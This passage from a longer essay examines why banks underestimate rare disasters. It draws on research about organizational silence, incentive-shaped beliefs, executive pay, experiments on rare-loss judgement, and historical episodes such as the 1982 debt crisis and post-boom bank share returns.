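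There is some evidence that the standing of risk staff matters. Becht and colleagues cite a study by Ellul and Yerramilli of the seventy-two largest American bank holding companies. About 80 per cent had a chief risk officer, but only 20 per cent placed that officer among their five highest-paid executives. Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. The most important component of the study's measure of risk management was the risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that were already cautious may have chosen to pay their risk officers well, so the pay itself may not have prevented the losses. The study also found little effect in normal times, which may help explain why banks see no great benefit in a powerful risk officer during a long calm.

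### Silence

Sometimes the board never hears of the danger. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the title phrase to mean the widespread withholding of information about potential problems by employees. In another article, *Sounds of Silence*, they attribute this silence partly to managers' fear of bad news, particularly from subordinates, and partly to unstated beliefs, such as that top management knows best or that disagreement is unhealthy.

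Employees learn from one another what it is unwise to say. If someone objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two even if they were unrelated. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) notes that keeping quiet may make sense for an employee who fears the manager's reaction, although it can prevent the organization from correcting its errors.

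Staff can also report a danger but understate it. Suppose an analyst puts the yearly chance of the shock at 2 per cent, and four managers in turn each find the estimate a little alarmist and reduce it by a third before it reaches the board. The board sees about 0.4 per cent, which is below the 0.5 per cent it will tolerate, so it approves the test and takes no action. The directors sincerely believe the risk is tolerable, and each manager could defend the reduction as a matter of judgement.

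If silence is the cause, confidential interviews with junior staff should reveal dangers missing from the board's papers. Morrison and Milliken expect many layers of management to reinforce silence, so the problem should be worse in firms that have them. Changing the directors' own pay would help only if it led them to ask more questions, and even then staff may filter their answers.

Silence about problems in general seems to be common. Morrison and Milliken report that 85 per cent of the working MBA students they interviewed had felt unable to raise a concern at work. They also cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. But a concern at work could be anything from a rude boss to an approaching bankruptcy, so we can infer little from these figures about how often staff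 suppress a failure scenario.

### How an incentive becomes a belief

Probably few managers do the sums in these examples. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, concluded from studies of executives that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates and pay particular attention to performance targets. Shapira's survey of seven hundred managers, in *Risk Taking*, found that they create scenarios rather than estimate probabilities. *High Stakes Decision Making* reports an experiment in which only 22 per cent of subjects looked for information about probabilities when evaluating risky managerial decisions.

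Managers who think this way could still respond to incentives. A manager with a profit target of $80 million will attend to whatever threatens this year's profit, and can easily put off dealing with a disaster that has no predicted date. March and Shapira also found that managers distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. A manager who sees herself as a skilled risk-taker may not recognise that her business is a bad gamble. On this account, changing the figure in a risk report from 1 to 4 per cent would have little effect on her decision, but changing her target might have a large effect.

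Incentives can also affect the estimate itself through motivated reasoning. Suppose the evidence is so thin that an honest analyst has a 30 per cent chance of concluding that the danger is low enough to ignore. Suppose also that the manager accepts a reassuring report at once but asks for another opinion after an alarming one, up to a total of three reports. If the analysts judge independently, she will get a reassuring report about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). Every analyst has been honest, and she may feel that she was especially careful because she checked the alarming reports.

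Morrison and Milliken describe a similar asymmetry in how people treat criticism. People often ignore it, dismiss it as inaccurate or attack the credibility of its source, and they find it less accurate when it comes from subordinates. When there is little data on a shock, the manager can put its probability at one in a thousand without saying anything she knows to be false.

At this point both explanations for a dismissal apply, because the manager sincerely believes the scenario is implausible, but she believes it because of her bonus. She might even put her own savings into the business, so she would appear innocently myopic in a test of whether people make the same mistake with their own money. Her private papers would contain no admission that she thought the scenario plausible.

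If incentives shaped the manager's belief, people with nothing at stake should tend to reach higher estimates from the same evidence. She should also have reached a higher estimate herself if she had seen the evidence before she knew which answer would pay. A bank could therefore ask people outside the business for estimates and decide in advance how many to collect.

### Whose incentives matter

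After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, official reports put much of the blame on short-term thinking by managers. Regulators encouraged banks to defer bonuses and pay them in shares, and gave shareholders votes on executive pay. These remedies depend on shareholders wanting a prudent bank.

Bebchuk and Spamann (2009), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, agree that short horizons could have contributed, but identify a separate problem that would remain even if every gain and loss arrived in the same year. In their example, a bank has $100 of assets, financed by $90 of deposits, $4 of other debt and $6 of shares. A holding company owns the shares, which it financed with $2 of debt and $4 from its own shareholders. The manager owns some of the holding company's shares, so she benefits from any gain, however large, but losses beyond the first $4 fall on other people.

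Suppose this bank takes a bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses $1 on average. The holding company's shareholders either gain $10 or lose $4, so they expect to gain $3, and the manager expects to gain in proportion. If she held options that paid out only when the share price rose, she could share in the gain if the bet won and lose nothing if it lost.

Becht and colleagues call the conflict between shareholders and creditors the primary governance problem in banks. They imagine a bank with $30 in assets and $30 in debts that spends $10 on a project with a 10 per cent chance of paying $80. If the project succeeds, the bank has $100, and the shareholders keep $70 after paying the debts. If it fails, the creditors have only $20 to share. On average, the shareholders gain $7 and the creditors lose $9. A manager who must hold her shares for another five years has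 the same reason to like the project, because the delay does not change who bears the loss.

Some of their evidence supports this. In the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, lenders without shareholders took significantly less risk than lenders with them. But Becht and colleagues also cite research on Germany's state-owned regional banks, whose losses in 2007 and 2008 were three times larger than those of private banks. They attribute this to directors who did not fully understand the risks. So having no private shareholders may remove one reason for taking excessive risks, but it doesn't protect a bank whose directors don't understand the risks.

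Becht and colleagues' main case study, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, is less conclusive than they suggest. After 40 per cent of shareholder votes opposed its pay report in 2017, the board replaced measures of capital with measures of shareholder returns in its executives' performance targets. Opposition fell below 20 per cent over the next two years, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Becht and colleagues argue that closer alignment with shareholders made failure more likely. But the bank paid out over 33 billion Swiss francs in bonuses and other variable pay over ten years in which it made a cumulative loss, and its share price fell almost to zero. This looks at least as much like managers doing well at the shareholders' expense.

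Both conflicts can exist in the same bank, and which one matters more depends partly on how much the shareholders have at stake. In the trading example, shareholders with more than $4 billion to lose would want to close the business, but the manager would want to keep it open. Paying her in shares she had to hold for many years could then help. With only $1 billion at stake, the shareholders would also want the business open, so aligning her interests with theirs would give her more reason to dismiss the shock. Bebchuk and Spamann (2010) accept that such pay reforms could stop risk-taking that is excessive even for shareholders, but not risk-taking that benefits shareholders and harms everyone else.

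They propose to pay executives a fixed percentage of the combined value of the shares and bonds issued by the bank and its holding company. In their $100 bank, those securities are worth $10 altogether. The bet described above would either add $10 to that total or wipe it out, so the manager would expect to gain nothing from it and would lose her reason to take it. Her pay would still not reflect the $2 that depositors or their insurer might lose.

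Becht and colleagues favour paying executives partly in bonds that absorb losses when a bank fails. Holders of such bonds lost $17 billion when Credit Suisse collapsed, so executives paid in them would have lost that part of their pay. Becht and colleagues would also let deposit insurers or supervisors nominate or appoint some directors. IESE Business School describes another proposal, under which regulators would adjust a bank's capital requirement whenever its managers' pay structure changed.

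These proposals focus on executives. Sepe and Whitehead argue in *Paying for Risk* that pay reformers wrongly assume executives will control other employees' risk-taking once their own pay is regulated. This matters for failure scenarios because the people who write and soften them often work several levels below the board.

Pay reform also depends on managers recognising the danger. If the manager of the trading business treats a 2 per cent chance of a shock as zero, she expects to lose nothing, however much of the $5 billion the bank would make her bear.

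## Experiments on how people judge rare losses

People who read the odds of a gamble often choose as though an unlikely outcome were more likely than it is, which psychologists call overweighting. This may help explain why people buy lottery tickets. People who have to learn the odds by trying the gamble tend to underweight the same outcome, choosing as though it were less likely than it is. Both terms describe choices, so a person can underweight a loss and still state its probability correctly.

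The bankers Guttentag and Herring described weren't given the odds that a whole class of borrowers would default. They learned from the years they lived through, so experiments in which people discover the odds through experience seem a better guide to their behavior than experiments that state the odds.

### Reading the odds and sampling them

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning with a hundred students at the Technion in Israel. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities of each gamble on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each press showed them one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked, free of charge, before choosing a button for the draw that counted. Each student faced three of six problems, so twenty-five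 students in each group answered each problem.

| Share who chose | Read the odds | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of winning 4 over a sure win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| A 20% chance of winning 4 over a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| A 10% chance of losing 32 over a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| An 80% chance of losing 4 over a sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32 over a sure win of 3 | 48% | 20% |
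| A 2.5% chance of winning 32 over a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice most like a bank's was between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The sure loss resembles an insurance premium, and the gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Students who sampled took the gamble twice as often as students who read the odds. But they were much less willing than the others to gamble on a 10 per cent chance of winning 32, so they had no general taste for risk. In both cases they chose as though the rare outcome hardly mattered.

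The stakes were tiny, with each point worth 2 cents and the disaster costing 64 cents. The researchers also counted any outcome with a probability of 20 per cent or less as rare, which would include events a bank expects several times a decade.

### How a small sample hides a loss

The typical student pressed the buttons about fifteen times in all, or each button about seven times. Suppose a hundred people each try the losing gamble seven times. About forty-eight of them (0.9⁷) never see the loss, thirty-seven see it once and fifteen see it more than once. The average frequency they observe is 10 per cent, which is the true rate. But the forty-eight who saw no loss will prefer the gamble to a sure loss of 3, while anyone who saw the loss at least once will avoid it. Nearly half the group therefore takes a bad gamble, although everyone counted correctly and nobody likes risk.

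Disaster myopia requires the average estimate to be too low, and here the average is correct. But if the hundred people were lenders competing for one borrower, the forty-eight who had never seen a loss would offer lower rates than the rest, and the loan could be priced as though lenders on average underestimated the risk.

Sampling luck does not explain all of the students' choices. All twelve who saw the 32-point loss less often than its true odds implied took the gamble, but so did six of the thirteen who saw it at least that often. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a dispute over this point. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error accounts for the difference between the two ways of learning. If so, no new theory of how people weigh rare events would be needed.

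*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) provides the largest body of evidence. It statistically combines many studies, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. People who sampled gave rare outcomes less weight than people who read the odds, by 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another. Both differences are much smaller than the 36-point average in the 2004 experiment.

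When people chose between a safe option and a risky one, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, it nearly disappeared on one measure and shrank substantially on the other. A bank choosing between government bonds and hotel loans faces the first kind of choice. If it has already decided to lend and is choosing between hotels and shipowners, these experiments give much less reason to expect it to neglect a rare loss.

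Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap, but their evidence doesn't show exactly how much of it small samples explain. People missed at least one possible outcome in 36 per cent of the trials where they chose how long to sample. In studies that tried to reduce or remove this sampling error, for instance by making everyone draw a hundred times, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, though it ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. That average is about a quarter lower than 20, but the studies used different problems and methods, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of how much sampling error contributes.

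They also looked separately at trials in which the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true odds. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such trials. But in *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found in two reanalyses and three new experiments that the gap reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. So there is good evidence that people overlook rare losses they have never experienced, but the evidence conflicts on whether they also underweight the ones they have.

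Recent draws seemed to matter more than earlier ones in the 2004 experiment, where the second half of a student's sample predicted 75 per cent of final choices and the first half only 59 per cent. Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people could stop sampling whenever they chose, and not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Perhaps people who are free to stop do so just after a draw that settles the matter for them. A banker cannot decide how many years of history to live through, so her position is closer to that of people given a fixed number of draws. The 2004 result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that old disasters fade from mind.

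### Insurance against a disaster

The insurance experiments that Guttentag and Herring cite for the threshold heuristic seem to contradict the usual finding about printed odds. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) found in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. In one version, people imagined drawing a ball from an urn and losing points if it was blue. One urn had 1 blue ball in 1,000 and a loss of 1,000 points, while another had 250 in 1,000 and a loss of 4 points. Insurance cost 1 point for either urn, which was exactly the average loss.

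Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* reports the results of a more elaborate version, in which people managed an imaginary farm. Insurance against each hazard cost $500, slightly more than the expected loss. Seventy-three per cent of players insured against a 25 per cent chance of losing $1,980. Only 33 per cent insured against a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $247,500, although they would have lost the farm if it happened.

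Slovic and colleagues offer two explanations. People may ignore probabilities below some threshold, or they may prefer a gamble to a certain loss, as some people do when they refuse to sell a falling share. Players also seem to have seen insurance as an investment, and a policy against a likely loss is more likely to pay out.

In *To Insure or not to Insure*, Theil got the opposite result with 118 students in Vienna in 2000. He described the odds as losses per thousand and the stakes as money, instead of using urns and points. Almost 60 per cent preferred to insure against a loss with a probability of one in a thousand, and the share fell steadily to 28 per cent as the probability rose to one in four. He concluded that the design of the earlier experiment had produced its result.

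That conclusion is probably too strong. Theil compared four groups of students, but only one had played for points and only his own group had seen the odds as losses per thousand. Any other difference between those groups could have produced the same result. He also doesn't explain the farm game, which used dollars. According to Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, that game lasted five hours and the players' real pay depended on their earnings. Still, a finding that can reverse when researchers change the wording is a weak basis for predicting what a bank's directors will do.

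A better explanation of the conflict may be that people divide into two camps. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, asked people to bid real money for insurance against losing $4. Average bids were close to the expected loss except when the chance of loss was 1 per cent. There, the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more. The same division appeared when the possible loss rose to $40, and it lasted through fifty rounds. An average can hide this division because people who ignore the danger and people who greatly overpay may cancel out.

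People still seem to divide over insuring against rare losses when the stakes are large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2011) reports an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague, as they are for a bank, fewer people would pay nothing and the rest would pay more. Experiments with exact odds may therefore exaggerate how often people ignore a danger whose probability nobody knows.

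In the same experiment, people's worry predicted what they would pay much better than the probability they had in mind. Multiplying a vague probability by a thousand had almost no effect on their offers. For the bank on the holiday coast, a difference of only twentyfold in the tour operator's chance of collapse decided whether the directors had to act. If the directors are like the people in this experiment, their concern could bear little relation to the official estimate.

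### Homeowners and their own money

Guttentag and Herring rely on a survey by Kunreuther and colleagues, which Kunreuther and Slovic summarise. It covered homeowners who could lose their houses, unlike laboratory subjects, who play with money the experimenter has given them. Interviewers spoke to 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas across the United States and 1,006 in eighteen earthquake-prone areas of California. About half had insurance against the hazard. Many knew nothing about the insurance available or misunderstood its terms, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it would do. Even those with definite views about the odds and costs often made choices inconsistent with those views.

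The survey is fairly good evidence that people neglect rare losses even when the money is their own. These homeowners had no bonus at stake, and a surprisingly large number of those without insurance expected no federal help after a disaster. Price doesn't obviously explain the neglect either, because subsidies covering 90 per cent of the premium had failed to stimulate sales of flood insurance.

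It is less clear that the homeowners underestimated the probability. Someone who is quite worried about floods may still be uninsured because they have never heard of flood insurance. The interviews also took place after people had decided whether to buy insurance, so insured owners may have learned about the hazard from the person who sold them the policy.

People may be more willing to protect themselves against a danger when they consider its probability over a longer period. A flood with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 22 per cent chance of happening at least once in twenty-five years. Kunreuther and Slovic report that people in the laboratory bought more insurance when they considered the longer period. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested a similar idea on seventy-nine people, mostly students, using the risks of driving. They told one group that about one trip in 3.5 million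 ends in a fatal accident, and the other that a lifetime of 40,000 trips carries about a 1 per cent chance of one. In the first group, 10 per cent expected the information to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39 per cent of the second expected to wear one more. But the first group also read a statement that belts were unnecessary, and the second read one that they were important, so the figures alone may not explain the difference.

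The directors on the coast tolerate a one in two hundred chance of failure each year, which amounts to about a 12 per cent chance of failure over twenty-five years if the yearly chance stays the same.

### Ease of recall

Guttentag and Herring's main evidence for the availability heuristic is a set of ten experiments by Tversky and Kahneman with 1,500 subjects. In one experiment, people heard a list of men's and women's names and judged which sex appeared more often. When the women on the list were more famous, people tended to say there had been more women, even though there were fewer. The famous names were easier to recall, and people took this as a sign that there were more of them.

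These experiments are convincing because the researchers knew the right answer, which was a count of things the subjects had just encountered or used every day. Guttentag and Herring note that Tversky and Kahneman thought their results applied equally to very infrequent events, where there is nothing to count. That extension is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it.

Ease of recall can also lead people to overestimate a danger. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. People generally overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They also gave higher estimates for some causes than for others that were equally frequent. So rarity alone does not make people underestimate a danger. If the availability heuristic is right, they underestimate a rare danger only when it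 is also hard to recall.

al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, suggest how this might fit with the threshold heuristic. They read the evidence as showing that people overweight low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones. The point at which one habit gives way to the other presumably varies between people, which would help explain why the bidders in the insurance experiments divided into two camps.

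### When the answer affects what people earn

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people are less biased if they see the evidence before they know which answer suits them. Pairs of people played the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident, read the same case materials and predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. The difference was much smaller when people learned their roles only after reading the materials.

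Mayraz obtained a similar result with price forecasts in *Wishful Thinking* (2011). He showed people charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. Some played farmers, who gained from a high price, and others played bakers, who gained from a low one. The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers did from the same charts.

Both experiments suggest that people with a stake in the answer can misjudge the evidence even when they would earn more by judging it honestly. Following the lawsuit experiment, a bank could ask staff to judge a failure scenario before telling them whose business it concerns. But neither experiment tested how people judge rare disasters. People have less evidence about a rare shock than a case file or a price chart provides, which probably leaves more room for bias, though it may also make them less confident in any answer.

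### Imagining that the failure has happened

One popular remedy is to assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight, and a reverse stress test starts in much the same way. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington studied it in *Back to the Future* (1989) by asking people to explain events presented as past or future, and as certain or merely possible. People gave fuller explanations when the event was presented as certain, but placing it in the past made little difference by itself. This suggests that directors can find more reasons for a failure by assuming it will definitely happen, without imagining that it already has.

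The experiment measured the explanations people produced, but not whether their reasons were correct or their forecasts improved. If a team lists ten causes of failure instead of seven, the three extra causes may or may not be real dangers.

The psychologist Gary Klein turned the idea into an exercise called the premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has failed and each write down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that the premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident at the start. The exercise may even work through the availability heuristic, since a failure that someone has just described in detail is easy to bring to mind.

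Suppose a bank writes down two failure scenarios, one with a true yearly chance of one in fifty and the other of one in a thousand. If the exercise makes both seem four times as likely, the directors may stop being dangerously complacent about the first, but they are no better at telling the two apart and may waste money on the second. Researchers could test whether the exercise improves judgement by collecting probability estimates from teams that had and had not done it, then comparing the estimates with what later happened, though this would work only for fairly frequent events.

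### From students to boards

*The future of decisions from experience* (2023) observes that research in this field mostly uses a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options after seeing samples of numbers. Bankers have more to lose than the students in these experiments and more help with the analysis. Higher stakes do lead people to draw more samples. In one study that Wulff and colleagues include, Hau and colleagues raised the payments tenfold, and the typical number of draws rose from 11 to 33. The choices of people who sampled still differed by 13 percentage points from those of people who read the odds.

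Experience in finance does not protect people from every error of this kind either. Haigh and List (2005), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, gave professional traders and students the same investment task. People in such tasks tend to take less risk when they see their results more often, even though the odds are the same, and the traders showed this tendency more strongly than the students. But the task had known odds and frequent losses, so we cannot infer that traders would also be worse at judging a rare disaster.

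A board could in principle judge rare losses better than any of its members. If seven directors each tried the losing gamble seven times and shared their results, the chance that none of them had seen the loss would be less than 1 per cent (0.9⁴⁹). But the directors of a real bank have mostly lived through the same quiet years in the same market, so together they have seen little more than any one of them has. A director who had worked through a crisis in another country would add more to the board's knowledge than another local banker would, provided she was willing to speak up.

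## Evidence from bank lending, market prices and bankers' pay

For most of the 1920s, foreign bonds sold in the United States looked very safe. Guttentag and Herring report that only two of about 800 issues had any interruption in payments, and that there was no major default between 1920 and 1930. By 1937, 84 per cent of the bonds issued in those years were in some degree of default.

The clean record of eight hundred bonds was closer to one good decade than to eight hundred separate successes, because the borrowers depended on the same world trade and the same supply of new loans. An investor who treated each issue as separate evidence would have put the chance of trouble too low, at about one in four hundred. Foreign borrowers sold $2.1 billion of new issues to American investors in the first six months of 1928 but only $450 million in the last six months of 1929, according to the economist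 Hang-Sheng Cheng, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in 1986. Australia had been using bonds to pay off its short-term debts, and in January 1929 investors in London took up only 16 per cent of a new Australian issue.

The defaults are evidence of how badly the bonds turned out, but not of what the buyers had expected. Hang-Sheng Cheng thinks the depression was so long and widespread that no amount of prudence could have spared the banks. At least one banker saw trouble coming, though late. In January 1931 he told the American ambassador in Berlin that short-term loans to Germany had grown too large for lenders to call in or refuse to renew without great danger to American finance.

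### The debt crisis of 1982

Guttentag and Herring's main example was Mexico's announcement in 1982 that it could no longer service its foreign debt. That December, nine large American banks had claims on Brazil equal to 48.8 per cent of their capital and claims on Mexico equal to 45.2 per cent, about $27 billion in total. If neither country had repaid anything, the banks would have lost about 94 per cent of their capital.

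American law limited a national bank's lending to any one borrower to 10 per cent of the bank's capital. But regulators treated borrowers in the same country as separate if each used its loan for its own business and could repay from its own income in local currency. This test did not account for what Guttentag and Herring call a transfer shock, in which a shortage of dollars at the country's central bank could make all the loans go bad together. A Mexican steelmaker and a Mexican airline might both have plenty of pesos but be unable to get the dollars they owed.

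Large exposures alone don't prove that the banks misjudged the danger, because we also need to know how likely they thought a default was. The same nine banks had claims on Japan worth 73.3 per cent of their capital, and few people would call that myopic.

The interest banks charged is one indication of how likely they thought default was. A lender who expects to lose half of any loan that defaults, and who adds 1 percentage point a year to cover default, is behaving as though the yearly chance of default is 2 per cent. Guttentag and Herring cite a study by Edwards that applied this kind of reasoning to loans to five Latin American countries between 1976 and 1980. The implied chance of default fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, rose slightly for Brazil and rose significantly only for Venezuela. All five had difficulty paying in the 1980s. Guttentag and Herring think the true danger was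 probably rising, because debts were growing and most loans had floating interest rates, so a rise in rates immediately made them harder to repay.

But competition can narrow margins even when bankers see as much danger as before. In a survey by the Group of Thirty, a body that studies international finance, 70 per cent of respondents said that aggressive pricing by lenders entering new markets was a very important pressure on margins. Some bankers may also have expected governments to prevent a default. So although falling margins are good evidence that banks weren't charging for the risk, they are weaker evidence that bankers had forgotten it.

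The banks' recent experience was reassuring. From 1971 to 1980, Citibank lost an average of 0.29 per cent on its foreign loans, compared with 0.70 per cent on its domestic ones. But two lists that a large Japanese bank gave Guttentag and Herring in early 1982 suggest that it could tell safe countries from risky ones. Its lending limits were highest for the United States, West Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland, but its largest loans were to Mexico, Brazil, Italy, England and Canada. Guttentag and Herring explain that the countries most eager to borrow are those that spend more abroad than they earn. The bank seems to have lent where demand was strongest, though it may also have thought Mexico safe enough.

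Guttentag and Herring warned of the danger before the crisis. In May 1980 they wrote that the chance of a shock appeared to be rising. In June 1981 they debated Jack Guenther of Citibank on whether a global debt crisis was looming, and argued that it was. At least one leading bank therefore heard their argument more than a year before the crisis. We don't know whether its executives disbelieved it or found it inconvenient.

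It is also unclear how wrong the bankers were about their own survival. Four years after Mexico's announcement, Hang-Sheng Cheng could find no major default, and no bank failure caused mainly by international lending. Central banks and the International Monetary Fund had lent to the debtors, and commercial banks had let them repay later. Rescheduled bank debt rose from $1.7 billion in 1982 to $113 billion in 1984. Cheng warned that the underlying problem was unresolved, but a banker who had privately expected a direct or indirect rescue would have felt vindicated in 1986. The episode is strong evidence that banks took on enormous exposures without charging much for them, but weaker evidence that they underestimated their own chance of insolvency.

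### A forecast of bank runs

Guttentag and Herring's warning about short-term borrowing is a better test of their theory, because they made it before the event. They measured how much of each large American bank's long-term lending relied on money that lenders could quickly withdraw. In March 1984 the figure was 82.5 per cent for Continental Illinois, which suffered its run two months later, and 81.6 per cent for Morgan Guaranty. It averaged 61.4 per cent for banks with more than $10 billion in assets and 18.7 per cent for banks with $1 billion to $3 billion.

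Guttentag and Herring also described how a run would develop. Some lenders would lose confidence and refuse to renew their loans, so the bank would have to offer higher interest, which others would take as a sign of distress. The bank would then turn to the central bank for a loan. The Federal Reserve had recently kept several insolvent banks going until it could dispose of them, so markets had come to see a large loan from it as a sign of insolvency. The loan would therefore drive away the remaining lenders, when it ought to reassure them. Because banks had little capital and had made similar loans, doubts about one could spread to others. They thought banks were very unlikely to change their habits before this happened.

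Much of this came true in 2007 and 2008. Depositors queued outside the British bank Northern Rock after news broke that the Bank of England was supporting it. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve began auctioning its loans, partly because banks feared that borrowing from it in the usual way would make them look weak. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lenders pulled back from other institutions too. Guttentag and Herring were less accurate about where the trouble would begin. They had concentrated on deposits that commercial banks placed with one another across borders, but many of the runs in 2007 and 2008 were on investment banks and on funds that commercial banks had set up off their balance sheets.

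The forecast deserves more credit for describing in detail how a run would spread than for the fact that a crisis occurred, because a lucky guess would probably have got much of the detail wrong. Someone who knew only that the last contagious run had been about fifty years earlier might have put the chance of another at 2 per cent a year, which gives a 35 per cent chance of at least one in the twenty-one years from 1986 to 2007. Someone who thought the danger was twice as great would have said 58 per cent. The higher estimate therefore made the crisis only about 1.7 times as likely, so the crisis is fairly weak evidence that the 2 per cent estimate was too low.

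Guttentag and Herring also measured how banks' dependence on short-term money changed between 1981 and 1984, a period that included the debt crisis. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets cut it by about a third, while the largest banks cut it by less than a tenth. If bankers were only responding to a vivid recent event, we might expect the largest banks to have reacted at least as strongly, since they had the most exposure. Their smaller response fits better with the hope of a rescue, which was more realistic for a very large bank. However, a change in the law had allowed banks to offer a new type of account that replaced some short-term borrowing, which makes the comparison less reliable.

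### A decade that was too calm

Even a bank that remembers recent history perfectly will underestimate a shock if it looks back over too short a period. In his 2009 speech, Haldane compared British data from the calm years between 1998 and 2007 with much longer records, some starting in the seventeenth century. Economic growth was about four times as variable over the long run as in the calm decade, and inflation was about seven times as variable.

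British regulators required banks to estimate their losses in a once-in-twenty-five-years recession. In 2007, a bank that looked for the worst year in the previous twenty-five would have found that the economy shrank by 1.4 per cent. Longer records suggested that a recession of that kind would shrink it by 3.8 per cent.

An error like this can happen without bias. More than a third of twenty-five-year periods would contain no such recession, so a bank using this method could easily miss one. But longer records were available, and a bank that ignored them would have reported lower risks and could have justified holding less capital. A risk modeller may have chosen the short record because it had better data, or a manager may have preferred the lower risk estimate it produced.

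Haldane also calculated how much a firm would underprice insurance against a fall in share prices if it based its charges only on the calm decade. It would charge about 45 per cent too little for insurance that paid out after any fall below the current price, and nearly 90 per cent too little for insurance that paid out only after prices had halved. The error is greatest for the rarest losses, as the theory of disaster myopia predicts.

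However, firms did not charge these prices. Since the crash of 1987, sellers of this kind of insurance have generally charged extra to cover a very large fall. Haldane's 90 per cent therefore measures how misleading the calm decade was, but not how far it misled people in the market. Many senior bankers in 2007 must also have remembered at least one of the previous two crises that Haldane counts as threatening the whole system, those of October 1987 and August 1998. He suggests that ten years may be long enough for risk managers to start treating the danger as zero, though he also reports that a banker blamed weak tests on incentives.

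### Bank shares after lending booms

To show that an error is systematic, researchers have to count the booms that ended quietly as well as those that ended in disaster. Baron and Xiong (2017) did this in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, using data on twenty developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They measured how quickly bank lending had grown relative to national income over the previous three years, then tracked bank share prices.

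They chose shareholders because shareholders lose heavily when banks fail, while depositors and other creditors often expect protection. Between 1930 and 1933, before the United States had deposit insurance, 39 per cent of banks failed, but depositors lost only 2.7 per cent of the money in the banking system.

The test assumes that shareholders would pay less for bank shares if they saw that a crash had become more likely. Suppose a bank share will be worth £100 next year, or £50 if there is a crash. If the chance of a crash is 2 per cent, the share is worth £99 today, ignoring interest and any reward for taking risk. If a lending boom raises the chance to 10 per cent, the price should fall to £95. Shareholders who buy at £95 will break even on average, while those who still pay £99 will lose an average of £4. Low average returns after lending booms would therefore suggest that shareholders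 had paid too much.

The table shows results for a boom in which lending grew one standard deviation faster than usual for the country. A crash is a fall in bank shares of at least 30 per cent in a single quarter. Returns are relative to a safe investment.

| Period after the boom | Usual chance of a crash | Added chance after the boom | Change in average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0% | 2.7 points | −3.2 points |
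| 2 years | 13.9% | 3.3 points | −6.0 points |
| 3 years | 19.3% | 5.4 points | −11.4 points |

After the largest 5 per cent of booms, bank shares did worse than the safe investment by an average of 17.9 per cent over two years and 37.3 per cent over three. This is difficult to explain by an appetite for risk. Investors who like risk might accept a smaller reward for holding risky shares, but they have no reason to hold shares they expect to do worse than a safe investment. Limited liability makes a gamble more valuable to shareholders, but it doesn't explain these returns either, because shareholders who valued the gamble correctly would still have made money on average.

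The average is very uncertain because lending booms in different countries often happen together. Baron and Xiong count only nineteen distinct historical episodes, and on their figures the true three-year loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 66 per cent. But they still find significant losses when they count each episode only once, and they find similar results for 1950 to 2003, a period that excludes both the Great Depression and the 2007–2008 crisis.

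Neglect of crashes seems to account for only part of the loss. If a crash cost shareholders half their money, raising the chance of one by 5.4 percentage points would reduce their average return by about 2.7 points, much less than the 11.4 points that Baron and Xiong found. Some of the difference may come from shares that fell slowly, without losing 30 per cent in any one quarter. Shareholders may also have been too optimistic about banks' ordinary profits.

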